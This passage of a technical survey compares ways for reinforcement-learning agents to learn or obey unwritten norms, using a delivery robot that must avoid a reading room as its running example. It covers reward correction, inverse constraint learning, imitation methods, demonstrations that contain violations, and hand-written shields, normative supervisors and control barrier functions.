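Yue and colleagues also compare how much data the two methods need. They assume the algorithm can pick any state and action and find out both where the action leads and what the expert would do in that state. Real recordings don't provide this information. If a colleague always avoids the reading room, for example, the recordings don't show what they would do inside it.

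With S states, A actions and a target error of ε, the following numbers of samples are enough, leaving out logarithmic terms:

> reward correction:  4γ² R²ₘₐₓ S A / ( (1 − γ)⁴ ε² )
>
> ICRL:  γ² σ² S A / ( (1 − γ)⁶ ε² )

Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward. The quantity σ depends on the largest reward and cost, and on the smallest non-zero difference between the value of an action and the value of following the expert.

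Ignoring constants, the ICRL bound is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9 and about 11 at γ = 0.7, the value used in the gridworlds. The extra factor arises because reward correction only has to make the expert's actions optimal, while ICRL also has to estimate whether each alternative would have earned more than the expert's choice, to determine whether it needs a cost.

The constants can matter even more. If the largest reward and cost are both 1, γ is 0.9 and the smallest difference in value is 0.1, then σ²/4 is roughly 1,000 and the ICRL bound is about 100,000 times the other one. Near-ties raise the bound because it takes many samples to tell whether a route nobody used would have been slightly better or worse.

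These figures are upper bounds on the number of samples needed, so ICRL might need far fewer than its bound. The error ε also refers to the correction in one case and to the cost function in the other. The bounds could plausibly explain slower learning, but they do not prove that ICRL must be slower.

### The transfer experiments

Yue and colleagues tested both methods on four 7-by-7 gridworlds with three seeds each. The agent received a reward only at the goal and incurred a cost of 1 for entering a forbidden square. In the original environments, the goal reward was 1 and the agent moved at random 5% of the time. The new environments raised the goal reward to 2, 7, 7 and 15 respectively, and the rate of random moves to 10%.

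Reward correction learned faster in the original environments. In the new ones, the transferred corrections led to policies that entered forbidden squares. The transferred cost functions reduced violations to zero, and the agents using them collected about as much reward as the expert.

The size of the rewards makes this a hard test for a fixed correction. When the goal is the only source of reward, multiplying its value by 7 does not change which route is best. If the designers had also multiplied the correction by 7, the agent would have faced the same choice as before, apart from the extra randomness. The result mainly shows that a penalty is measured in units of reward and has to change when those units do. In a real project, somebody would have to notice that the penalty needs rescaling, which is harder when several rewards change by different amounts.

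Yue and colleagues also tested transfer on the half-cheetah task, using a new environment that increased the rewards by 10% and added random noise to the robot's observations. The basic version of Hugessen and colleagues' method learned faster in the original environment but broke the rule in the new one, where the ICRL cost function did better. Either change could have caused the violations, and three seeds on one task are not much evidence. Yue and colleagues did not test the full version of the method.

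### Two ways to reuse what was learned

Hugessen and colleagues propose reusing the learned penalty function as the cost in a new constrained problem, where a new multiplier scales it to suit the new rewards. Their claim that the method loses nothing in transfer is about this use, so it need not contradict these results.

In the reading-room example, the learned function assigns 5 to the shortcut. This was too small when the function was used as a fixed penalty, because at 3 points per step the shortcut scores 12 points more than the corridor before any penalty. The constrained learner uses the same function but multiplies it, starting at 1 and raising the multiplier while the robot still takes the shortcut. Once the multiplier passes 2.4, the penalty exceeds 12 and the robot returns to the corridor.

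The two papers therefore cover different combinations:

| | Reused as a fixed penalty | Reused as a cost with a new multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Learned as a penalty | Yue and colleagues: violations in new environments | Hugessen and colleagues: nothing lost, but not tested |
| Learned as a cost | Neither paper | Yue and colleagues: no violations in new gridworlds |

Yue and colleagues changed both how the algorithm learned the function and how the agent used it afterwards. The reading-room calculation suggests that how the agent uses it matters more. One could check this by reusing a single learned correction both as a penalty and as a constraint in the same new environment.

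Hugessen and colleagues' theorem supports their claim in principle, since it shows that the two games have the same solutions up to scale. However, each game has many solutions, and two training procedures may reach different ones. Some of these solutions would make poor constraints even though they work well as penalties.

For example, a bonus of 5 for using the corridor has the same effect on the robot as a penalty of 5 for entering the reading room. Yue and colleagues' definition of reward correction allows either. But in a building without the corridor, the bonus would not keep the robot out of reading rooms, and because it is a negative cost, it cannot serve as a prohibition. Hugessen and colleagues largely avoid this problem by pushing the learned costs towards positive values.

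Small errors in a learned penalty can also cause problems when it is reused as a constraint. Suppose the algorithm learns a penalty of 6 for the reading room and a spurious 0.1 for each step in the corridor. With these penalties, the corridor still scores higher, by 9 to 8. But a constraint with a budget of zero would forbid both routes, so whoever reuses the function has to choose a threshold that separates real prohibitions from noise.

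Both kinds of learned function can also depend on how the original environment responded to actions, as in Qadri and colleagues' result about stopping distances. Refitting a multiplier cannot correct this dependence, because it changes the weight of the whole cost function without moving a misplaced boundary.

### When some violations are allowed

Yue and colleagues' guarantee depends on the budget being zero. Under a soft constraint, an action with a positive cost may still be allowed, so the exact size of the cost matters, and the demonstrations often don't determine it.

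They illustrate this with a shortcut whose true cost is 1 when the budget is 0.8. (Discounting multiplies both numbers by the same amount, so it is omitted here.) The expert avoids the shortcut, and an algorithm could explain that by learning a cost of 0.85, which is also over the budget. In the new environment, the agent's attempts to enter the shortcut succeed only 90% of the time. The true expected cost is then 0.9, so the shortcut is still forbidden, but the expected cost under the learned value is 0.765, which is within the budget, so the agent is allowed to try it.

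Even so, a learned cost function has an advantage when only the rewards change. Yue and colleagues repeated one of the gridworld tests with a small positive budget and the same dynamics. The transferred correction was safe when the goal was worth 1, 1.2 or 1.4, but unsafe at 1.6, 1.8 and 2. The transferred cost function was safe at all six values.

A policy's cost does not depend on the reward, so a higher reward may strengthen the agent's incentive to break the rule but does not lower the learned cost of breaking it. This protection is incomplete because new rewards can lead the agent to states where the learned cost is wrong. Yue and colleagues recover their full guarantee for soft constraints only if the dynamics stay the same and the old best policy is still best in the new environment.

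A fixed penalty also can't reliably enforce a soft constraint on the original task. Suppose people cut through the reading room on one trip in ten, and the robot should do the same. The robot always goes in if the penalty is below 4 and never does if it is above 4. At exactly 4 the routes score the same, so going in every time is as good as going in one time in ten.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this problem disappears if the agent also receives a suitable bonus for randomness. With that bonus, some penalty produces exactly the same best policy as the constraint. If the robot chooses routes with probability proportional to exp(score), as in the maximum-entropy model, a penalty of about 6.2 makes it cut through on one trip in ten.

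That penalty is still specific to the task. At 3 per step, with the same penalty of 6.2, the robot would go through on more than 99% of trips, and limiting it to one trip in ten would take a penalty of about 14.2. A constrained learner could find the new value if it knew the budget. The penalty does not record the budget, so the designers would have to keep the demonstrations or at least note how often people went in.

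The bonus for randomness also means that no finite penalty can fully enforce a hard constraint. If the robot chooses in proportion to exp(score), it still enters the reading room on 27% of trips with a penalty of 5, and a larger penalty only makes this rarer.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also show what can go wrong when a norm is lifted. Their algorithm is given the constraint and learns the reward, which is the reverse of the ICRL problem. In one example, an agent chooses between two actions worth 0 and 2. Without a constraint it would choose the better action 88% of the time, but a rule limits it to 75%.

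An IRL algorithm that ignores the rule can explain this behaviour by setting the difference in reward to 1.1 instead of 2. If the rule is then abolished, an agent trained on the learned reward will still choose the better action only 75% of the time. The learned reward mixes the task reward with the effect of the rule, and designers can't tell from it which part to remove. Reward correction avoids this problem because it keeps the original task reward separate, so designers can delete the correction.

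### Splitting a learned reward in two

One earlier paper comes close to testing Hugessen and colleagues' proposal. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, learn a function as part of a reward and then reuse it as a constraint with a new multiplier. Their method does not need to know the task reward, only which features it could depend on:

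1. Learn a single reward from the demonstrations with maximum-entropy IRL.
2. Among the allowed task rewards, find the one whose policy comes closest to the demonstrators' behaviour.
3. Subtract it from the learned reward. Treat what is left, with its sign reversed, as the cost function.
4. In a new setting, write a new task reward and train a constrained policy, adjusting the multiplier as usual. The cost limit is the highest cost that the learned function gives to any demonstrated step.

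The last step deals with small errors like the 0.1 per step in the corridor, because a limit of 0.1 would allow the corridor and still rule out the reading room.

The result depends on which task rewards the designers allow in step 2. In the reading-room example, a reward that favours long walks fully explains the detour, so if the designers allowed that reward, subtracting it could leave no rule. Jang and colleagues excluded such explanations by choosing the features by hand and using task rewards that are highest at the goal. Their method therefore still relies on knowing roughly what the demonstrators wanted.

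In their main test, a simulated robot had to carry an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. The algorithm learned from 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object, and the researchers then tested it in 6,000 new environments with three types of object. A trial counted as a success if the tray reached its goal with the object still upright.

The new method succeeded in up to 89.1% of trials. With unfamiliar objects, its success rate was up to 72% higher than that of ICRL, the next best method. ICRL did reasonably well when start and goal positions resembled those in the demonstrations, but its success rate dropped sharply with unfamiliar objects. Imitation-based methods that also added a learned term to a known reward did worst, apparently because they ruled out too much.

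Jang and colleagues think the ICRL constraints failed because they still contained parts of the original task. To check, they measured the correlation between each method's learned constraint and the true task reward in a simpler environment. It was close to zero for their method and much higher for the others.

So a function learned as part of a reward can transfer better than one learned as a constraint, at least when the designers separate it from the task. This supports Hugessen and colleagues' general idea, but their method has no such separation step. Jang and colleagues did not test their function as a fixed penalty, so we cannot tell from their results how much the new multiplier contributed.

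They then ran the method on a real robot arm. After 16 demonstrations with the bar-shaped object, the arm carried a T-shaped one without tilting it far. They present this as a demonstration and give no success rates. Keeping an object upright is also a physical requirement rather than a social norm.

### Keeping to the right-hand lane

*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a follow-up to Hugessen and colleagues' paper, tests their method on something closer to a norm. It uses small robot cars in Duckietown, a miniature road system for driving research. The cars are rewarded for driving forward, and the unwritten rule is to stay in the right-hand lane. Drivers follow this convention and expect others to do the same, although here the demonstrations came from a program that could read the car's exact position from the simulator.

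The experiment compared four ways of training the car in simulation, with three seeds and 50 evaluation episodes:

| Training | Progress along the road | Keeping to the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for speed only | Good | Worst |
| Reward for speed plus a learned penalty | Good | Better, with nearly twice the time in lane on a large loop |
| Reward written by people to balance both | Hardly any | Good |
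| Reward learned entirely from demonstrations | Hardly any | Fairly good |

The two cars that kept to their lane best did so mainly by not moving. The car with the learned penalty made the most useful compromise, but it left its lane more often than those two. Without a budget to set how much lane-breaking to tolerate, the balance depended on how large a penalty the algorithm happened to learn.

The researchers then put the best of the three trained policies on a real car, which made a few successful turns around a loop built to match the simulated one. This tested whether the finished policy would work outside the simulator, but not whether the learned penalty would work in a new task. The experiment also had no ICRL baseline with a multiplier.

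### Transfer when only the environment changes

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recently studied when a whole learned reward can carry over to an environment that responds differently to the agent's actions. They prove that a learned reward works across all nearby changes in dynamics and all cost budgets only if the algorithm has recovered the true reward up to an added constant. Demonstrations from a single environment usually don't determine the reward that precisely unless the designers restrict the possible rewards in advance.

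One remedy is to collect demonstrations under several different dynamics. For the delivery robot, this might mean watching people with heavy trolleys as well as people walking normally. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that reduces the number of demonstrations needed by choosing the environment for each one. It first tries each available environment in turn, then concentrates on those that would most reduce uncertainty about the reward.

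*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a different approach for cases where the designers already know the new environment. The algorithm takes that environment into account while learning from the old one, instead of learning a reward first and transferring it afterwards.

Both approaches could make a learned correction more reliable when a robot moves to a building with slippery floors. However, they assume that the agent should pursue the same reward in both places, so they do not solve the reading room problem at 3 per step. In that case, the floors and the robot are unchanged, and the penalty fails because the owners have changed how much they value the robot's time.

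## Copying behaviour, and demonstrators who break the rule

Reward correction and ICRL both need an accurate task reward. Imitation learning does not, because it trains a policy to copy what the demonstrators did, whatever their reasons. The drawback is that the norm exists only as part of the copied behaviour.

### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning treats imitation as a prediction problem:

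1. Split the demonstrations into pairs, each consisting of a state and the action the demonstrator took there.
2. Train a network π to predict the action from the state, by maximising the average of Σₜ ln π(aₜ|sₜ) over the demonstrations.
3. Let the network control the robot.

Copying demonstrators' behaviour needs no simulator, and Hugessen and colleagues note that it tends to work well with very large datasets. But errors accumulate, because the network learns only from states the demonstrators reached and is unreliable elsewhere.

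Suppose a robot trained to copy demonstrations makes a wrong move on 1% of steps and can't find its way back afterwards. It spends an average of about 0.5 steps off course on a 10-step trip and about 37 on a 100-step trip, roughly seventy times as many. If it could recover immediately, the number would only grow tenfold.

This is a problem for norms, because compliant demonstrators never show how to recover from a near-violation. If the robot drifts into the doorway of the reading room, it has no example of anyone backing out. The DAgger algorithm addresses this by letting the learner act and then asking an expert what to do in the states it reached. According to Hugessen and colleagues, this can produce strong policies with relatively few questions, but someone who knows the norm must be available to answer them.

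### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) lets the policy practise. It trains a second network, the discriminator D, to tell the demonstrators' steps from the policy's:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train D to output values near 1 for the demonstrators' steps and near 0 for the policy's.
3. Train the policy by reinforcement learning, with ln D(s, a) as its reward.
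4. Repeat until D can no longer separate the two.

With GAIL, a robot that drifts towards the reading-room door earns a low reward and learns to turn back. GAIL therefore copes better with small errors than cloning does, but the robot needs a simulator or a real building to practise in.

Designers can extract a reward function from AIRL's discriminator but not from GAIL's. If training succeeds, GAIL's discriminator outputs ½ wherever the robot and the demonstrators go, so its output does not show what the demonstrators value.

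### A new destination

Suppose the robot's owners now want parcels taken to a storeroom. The storeroom is 5 steps away through the reading room, or 12 steps by the corridor and then a side passage that no demonstrator has used. With the usual rewards, these routes score 15 and 8 respectively.

If the cloned policy's state doesn't include the destination, the robot will keep delivering to the old office. If it does, the robot's behaviour with a new destination is unpredictable, because the network was trained on only one. More training with GAIL doesn't help, because GAIL still rewards the robot for resembling people on their way to the office. With either method, the designers need new demonstrations of trips to the storeroom.

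With ICRL, they could write a new task reward and keep the old cost function. The robot would then take the 12-step route, provided the cost function did not also rule out the side passage.

Agents trained by imitation also generally can't outperform their demonstrators. Hugessen and colleagues give the example of electricity networks, where human operators supervise automatic controls. An operator's choices may be inefficient but still follow safety rules that nobody has written down. A company that wanted to improve efficiency while keeping those rules would have to separate them from the inefficient choices, which a copied policy doesn't do.

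### Turning GAIL into a baseline

GACL, the adapted version of GAIL that researchers use as a baseline for ICRL, keeps the task reward r and adds the logarithm of the discriminator's output:

> r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln D(s, a)

Where D is close to 1, the second term is close to zero and the agent simply pursues its task. As D approaches 0, the penalty grows without limit, so in theory GACL can enforce a hard constraint without a Lagrange multiplier. GACL receives the same task reward as ICRL, so comparing the two is fairer than comparing ICRL with ordinary GAIL.

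Liu and colleagues compared GACL with MECL, the maximum-entropy method described earlier, and two others that also use a multiplier. BC2L trains an ordinary classifier to separate the demonstrators' steps from the learner's, without the maximum-entropy model. VICRL, which they introduced, learns a probability distribution over how permissible each action is, instead of a single value. This tends to make the agent more cautious where the data are inconclusive.

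Each cell below gives the feasible reward, then the share of episodes with a violation:

| Task | GACL | BC2L | MECL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 3,478; 0% | 870; 47% | 3,025; 40% | 3,806; 0% |
| Ant | 7,214; 0% | 11,956; 0% | 8,546; 0% | 13,670; 2% |
| Pendulum | 0.85; 100% | 5.73; 58% | 1.02; 73% | 6.64; 39% |
| Walker | 28; 0% | 49; 0% | 127; 19% | 93; 7% |
| Swimmer | 578; 42% | 142; 84% | 64; 88% | 191; 59% |
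| Highway, speed | −19.1; 14% | −0.3; 33% | 1.0; 31% | −0.9; 24% |
| Highway, distance | −17.0; 19% | 3.8; 33% | 2.2; 41% | 4.6; 31% |

GACL had the lowest violation rate, or tied for it, on six of the seven tasks, partly because it performed poorly on some of them. On the highway it left the road much more often than the other methods, and on the walker it earned less than a quarter of MECL's reward. Liu and colleagues conclude from the highway results that adding penalties directly to the reward can produce a much worse policy.

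GACL's results on the half-cheetah and swimmer are harder to dismiss. On the half-cheetah, GACL never broke the rule and earned slightly more reward than MECL, although MECL's results varied so much that the difference in reward means little. On the swimmer, GACL earned nine times as much reward as MECL, with about half the violations. VICRL earned the most reward on four tasks, but no method was best on every task.

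When Liu and colleagues imposed both highway rules at once, rewards fell sharply but violation rates hardly changed. Social settings usually involve several norms, so this test is more relevant to them than the single-rule versions.

### The results behind a stronger claim

Baert and colleagues tested their causal-entropy method against GACL, the maximum-entropy method and VICRL. They present the comparisons as curves.

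As they increased the share of random moves in their gridworld, their own method lost a little reward and broke the rule slightly more often. The maximum-entropy method and VICRL did well at low levels of randomness but failed at higher ones, as expected of methods that treat random outcomes as part of the agent's choice. GACL always had the most reward and the most violations. In Liu and colleagues' grids, GACL was the only one of their four methods that did not closely match the expert's behaviour.

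Randomness may matter less on other tasks. Liu and colleagues added noise to the half-cheetah's movements and found that ICRL methods generally still worked until the noise became large. A moderate amount reduced violations for MECL and BC2L, because it led them to learn stricter constraints.

In the robot tasks, Baert and colleagues' method did about as well as the others on the ant, and earned more reward with fewer violations on the half-cheetah, walker and pendulum. On the swimmer, GACL earned more reward but also broke the rule more often. Their method did much better than the others on the highway task, which they attribute to the unpredictability of traffic.

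Some of this lead may come from pretraining. Before learning any costs, they trained the network to compress states into a short list of features and reconstruct the states from it. With this pretraining, the swimmer broke the rule on 0.2% of its steps and the pendulum on 11%, compared with 22% and 23% without it.

In the transfer test, the new method did slightly better than the maximum-entropy method on both the disabled ant and the point robot. GACL and VICRL did much worse, with less reward and more violations.

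### Whether GACL is a fair test of reward learning

Baert and colleagues conclude that IRL methods are unsuitable for learning constraints. Their theoretical argument is that IRL can't distinguish forbidden states from low-reward ones, but this applies to methods that aren't given the task reward. GACL is given it, so the experiments don't test the argument.

They also test only one baseline, GACL, which is weak because it comes from an imitation method that was never meant to recover a reusable reward. Hugessen and colleagues point out that earlier ICRL papers sometimes included a simple IRL baseline but never tried to optimise IRL for inferring constraints. Their own optimised penalty method generally outperformed MECL. Even allowing for the different policy optimisers, this refutes a general claim that IRL can't infer constraints.

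The transfer result is stronger evidence against GACL. Baert and colleagues reused the learned costs with a new multiplier, as Hugessen and colleagues recommend for a learned penalty. This worked badly with GACL's discriminator. Hugessen and colleagues' own penalty function might do better, but they did not run this test.

### Demonstrations that contain violations

So far, the demonstrators have nearly always followed the rule. Real people break rules more often, and under Scobee and Sastry's original model a single violation rules out the correct constraint. Neural versions give each action a degree of permissibility, so a violation makes the correct constraint less likely but doesn't rule it out.

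Liu and colleagues tested the effect of rule-breaking demonstrations on the half-cheetah. They made the expert take random actions while recording its demonstrations, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the trajectories contained a forbidden step. As that share grew, the trained agents committed more violations and earned less feasible reward. GACL and BC2L degraded most. MECL was the most robust, although its performance dropped significantly at 80%.

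Hugessen and colleagues later used the same data to compare GACL, MECL and the full version of their penalty method:

| Violating trajectories | GACL | MECL | Improved penalty method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No feasible reward | Violations near zero | Violations near zero, significantly more reward than MECL |
| 50% | No feasible reward | Violations near zero | Violations near zero, more reward but not significantly |
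| 80% | No feasible reward | Violations near zero | Violations near zero, more reward but not significantly |

The two papers seem to disagree about MECL at 80%. The drop Liu and colleagues saw may have been mainly in reward. Hugessen and colleagues also averaged only the middle half of the results, which can hide a bad training run.

GACL's formula suggests why it fails so easily. An optimal discriminator's output for a place is the demonstrators' visits divided by the total visits by demonstrators and the robot. If one person in fifty cuts through the reading room and the robot always does, the output for the shortcut is 0.02/1.02, and its logarithm, which acts as the penalty, is about −3.9. The shortcut then scores 14 − 3.9 = 10.1, just above the corridor's 10, so the robot keeps using it. With no rule-breakers, the penalty would have no limit. This calculation treats the choice of route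 as a single step. If the penalty applied at several steps, it would take more rule-breakers to make GACL fail.

MECL and the improved penalty method can keep raising the effective penalty for as long as the robot enters more often than people do. Once the robot stays out altogether, people enter more often than it does, and the same comparison lowers the penalty again. In principle, these methods should therefore drift towards the demonstrators' own rate of violation, so this mechanism doesn't explain how they kept violations near zero when 80% of the trajectories contained one.

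The way Liu and colleagues created the violations probably helped. A trajectory counts as violating if it contains even one forbidden step, and a half-cheetah episode has 1,000 steps, so forbidden steps may have been a small part of the data. These steps also came from random actions, so they were mistakes that didn't benefit the expert.

People often break social norms on purpose to save time or effort. If 80% of the staff cut through the reading room, their recordings would look like those of people who had no rule against it. An algorithm could reasonably infer that there was no rule, or that it had lapsed. It would need evidence missing from the recordings, such as readers' complaints, to learn that the rule still applied. The half-cheetah tests are therefore encouraging about clumsy demonstrators but provide little evidence about self-interested ones.

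### Learning caution from human demonstrations

Another approach uses the demonstrations to make the agent cautious, without inferring a constraint or simply copying. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, introduced SafeQIL, which changes how the agent estimates Q, the long-term value of an action. A discriminator estimates how likely it is that each state belongs to the demonstrations, and the algorithm weights two kinds of update accordingly:

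- *Familiar states:* the agent learns from the task reward as usual.
- *Unfamiliar states:* a penalty replaces the task reward. The algorithm also pushes Q down if it exceeds the value at the most similar demonstrated state.

The second update keeps the robot from entering the reading room to earn a high task reward. If the robot ends up there anyway, it can still learn to leave, because the penalties end when it returns to the corridor.

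Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks with hazards or boundaries to avoid. For each task, a person controlled the robot by keyboard and recorded 40 demonstrations without a single violation, so this was not a test of rule-breaking. They compared it with the maximum-entropy ICRL method under two sets of training settings, with VICRL, and with SAC-GAIL, an imitation method that learns only from the discriminator's reward. Each cell gives the average reward, then the average safety cost per episode:

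| Method | Reach goals | Circle | Press buttons | Push an object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrator | 11.4; 0 | 24.3; 0 | 14.1; 0 | 7.5; 0 |
| No constraint (SAC) | 27.5; 49 | 58.8; 392 | 19.5; 299 | 1.5; 245 |
| SafeQIL | 5.3; 34 | 27.1; 29 | −3.8; 70 | −0.6; 57 |
| SAC-GAIL | 7.2; 45 | 11.9; 34 | 0.1; 98 | 0.8; 88 |
| ICRL, first settings | 23.2; 63 | 28.4; 178 | 0.3; 222 | 0.0; 203 |
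| ICRL, second settings | −0.5; 43 | 8.2; 34 | −15.8; 146 | 1.2; 179 |
| VICRL | 21.9; 63 | 26.3; 5 | −14.1; 35 | −9.1; 56 |

SafeQIL had a lower cost than unconstrained training on every task. But its reward was negative on the button and pushing tasks, so it made very little progress on them. The human got a higher reward than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks and never incurred any cost.

SAC-GAIL's results are surprising if imitation is considered a weak way to learn constraints. SAC-GAIL had a lower cost than either version of ICRL on the button and pushing tasks, and about the same cost as the better version on the other two. VICRL had a lower cost than SAC-GAIL on every task except reaching goals, but it did much worse at pressing buttons and pushing.

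But these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the learning method, because SafeQIL and SAC-GAIL used SAC, while the ICRL methods used PPO, which was less safe on some tasks even without demonstrations. On the button task, unconstrained PPO had costs of 432 and 460 under the two settings, compared with 299 for SAC. The experiments also used only three seeds, and SafeQIL's cost on the button task had a standard deviation of 73, which was larger than its average.

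Papadopoulos and Vouros then increased the number of demonstrations on two of the tasks from 40 to 80, 160 and 320. Most methods got worse, although SAC-GAIL partly recovered with 320. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the human's strategy changed between recording sessions, so similar states were paired with conflicting actions. They suggest giving the policy a memory of earlier steps so that it can identify which strategy it is following. Recordings of many different people would probably vary even more, so collecting more of them may not help a learner that treats everyone as following one strategy.

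## Writing the rules by hand

A hand-written safety filter needs no demonstrations, but whoever writes the rule must know the norm, express it in a formal language and give the filter enough information about the world to apply it.

### Shielding

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, write rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. One of the simplest rules would be "always stay out of the reading room". The logic can also express timing. In their water tank example, the valve can't be switched again for three seconds after each switch.

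A shield can only enforce rules that are broken at an identifiable moment. It can enforce "return the book within 14 days" but not "return the book eventually", because the borrower can always return it later.

The procedure has five steps:

1. Translate the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that reads observations and actions one at a time and enters an error state when the agent breaks the rule.
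2. Write a coarse model of the environment. It can leave out probabilities and irrelevant detail, but it must include everything that could happen.
3. Combine the two into a game. On each turn the environment picks any observation the model allows, and the agent responds with an action. The agent loses if the automaton reaches the error state.
4. Find the states from which the agent can avoid losing for ever. Start with all states except the error state, remove any from which the environment can force the agent out of the set, and repeat until the set stops shrinking.
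5. While the agent is running, block every action that might take it out of this set.

Step 4 makes the shield intervene early. The tank holds 100 litres, and an open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, while there may be no outflow. The level could rise by 6 litres in three seconds, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A shield for a heavy trolley would likewise make it brake well before the reading-room door.

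The states that a shield excludes correspond to the backward reachable tube that ICRL recovers. But the shield's designers supply the rule and the model of motion separately, so if they replace the trolley with a more agile one, they can keep the rule and recompute the shield.

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions at each step. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose and replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. The post-posed version works with a policy that has already been trained, including a neural network nobody can interpret. If the agent submits a ranking of actions, the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. Designers have to leave a post-posed shield running after training because the agent may still propose unsafe actions.

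Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one action available. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in the model. All of these guarantees depend on the model, so the agent may break the rule if the environment does something the model excludes. A coarser model is less likely to leave something out, but it makes the shield more restrictive, because the shield must guard against everything the model allows.

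The shields were tested on a robot in two gridworlds, a simulated car, the Atari submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. A desktop computer built the shields for the grids, the car and the tank in about two seconds or less. Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in every domain and usually learned faster. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. On one grid, a large penalty for unsafe actions was a poor substitute for a shield, because the unshielded agent trained with it never reached the top score.

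These rules concern walls, bombs, oxygen and water levels, not social norms. The grid models were also exact, which would be hard to achieve for a building full of people.

### Normative supervisors

Temporal logic describes what happens and when, but has no special terms for what an agent ought to do or may do. *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) adds a *normative supervisor* to a trained agent. The supervisor contains a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic, a logic of obligation, permission and prohibition in which a rule applies unless something overrides it.

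At each step, the supervisor works roughly as follows:

1. Translate the current state and the available actions into statements that the logic can use, such as "moving forward enters the reading room".
2. Derive from these facts and the written norms what the agent must and must not do now.
3. Let the agent's preferred action through if it complies. Otherwise, use the compliant action that the agent rates highest.
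4. If no action complies, pick the lesser violation.

A shield has no equivalent of step 4. If its rules contradict each other, the agent cannot win the game, and the designers cannot build a working shield. Neufeld and colleagues designed the supervisor to handle cases where ethical requirements appear to contradict each other or where the agent cannot comply.

Writing norms for a supervisor often takes several layers of definition. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses a small version of Pac-Man, in which the player collects pellets in a maze while avoiding a ghost. A power pellet temporarily lets Pac-Man eat the ghost for 200 points. The norms require Pac-Man to be benevolent at all times. Another rule classifies eating a person as not benevolent, and further rules have to define what counts as eating the ghost.

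For the delivery robot, the top-level norm might be "be considerate". Its designers would then have to write that disturbing readers is inconsiderate and that driving past them counts as disturbing them, and specify which map positions are inside the reading room. A mistake at any level would make the supervisor enforce the wrong rule.

Hand-written norms are easy to change. Neufeld and colleagues chose their logic partly because it can accommodate such changes and is simple enough to compute with. If a library opens its reading room to robots, the designers can delete one rule without collecting new demonstrations or retraining the agent. They can also trace each blocked action to the norm that blocked it. Kasenberg and Scheutz's algorithm uses similarly readable logical rules, but learns them from behaviour.

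The supervisor's guarantee is weaker than a shield's. In its original form, the supervisor checks the agent's current options but not whether a permitted move could lead somewhere with no permitted moves left. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) illustrates this problem using a Pac-Man who must not eat ghosts. A vulnerable ghost can run into him, so a second rule forbids him from stopping where this could happen. He could still eat a ghost despite that rule.

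One response, taken in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, is to consult the supervisor during training as well, so that the agent can learn to avoid such positions. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use temporal logic instead, and describe integrating deontic logic efficiently into learning agents as an open problem. Neufeld (2024), in *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving*, notes that existing methods for teaching norms to reinforcement-learning agents can still handle only some systems of norms.

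### Control barrier functions

A robot's motors take continuous commands, such as a speed or a force, so its designers cannot list every possible action. Engineers often use a *control barrier function* for this case. It is a function B of the robot's state x that is zero or positive in the allowed region and negative outside it. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, give the standard condition. In every relevant state, the robot must have some command u for which

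> dB/dt + α(B(x)) ≥ 0

Here dB/dt is the rate at which B changes under command u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition lets B fall while the robot is well inside the allowed region, but only more and more slowly as the robot nears the edge, where B cannot fall at all.

Suppose B is the robot's distance from the reading-room door in metres, and α(B) = 0.5B. The robot's speed towards the door, in metres per second, can then be at most half of B. The limit is 1 m/s at two metres from the door, 0.25 m/s at half a metre, and zero at the door itself.

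The filter has three steps:

1. Get a command from the robot's ordinary controller, which can ignore the rule.
2. If the command satisfies the condition, carry it out.
3. Otherwise, carry out the closest command that does satisfy it.

Step 3 is usually a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve while the robot moves. If the robot starts in the allowed region, it will stay there for as long as the filter runs.

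This guarantee requires accurate equations of motion and a suitable B. For a robot that can stop instantly, B can be the distance from the door. For a heavy trolley, B must also depend on speed. Finding B takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables, so some researchers train a neural network to approximate it, but they lose the guarantee.

| Filter | What people write | What else it needs | What it guarantees |
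|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | A rule in temporal logic | A coarse model that includes everything the environment might do | No violations, if the model is right |
| Normative supervisor | Obligations, permissions, prohibitions and exceptions | A translation of states and actions into the terms of the norms | A compliant action whenever one is available at that step |
| Control barrier function | The boundary of the allowed region, as a formula | Equations of motion | The robot stays inside the boundary, if the equations are right |

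### The filter at the reading-room door

The designers can give the delivery robot a shield with the rule "always stay out of the reading room" and a map of the building. The shield works from the first delivery. The rule does not depend on the reward, so the robot still stays out if its owners set a penalty of 3 points per step. It also does not matter whether people take the corridor to get coffee, because the shield is not learned from their behavior.

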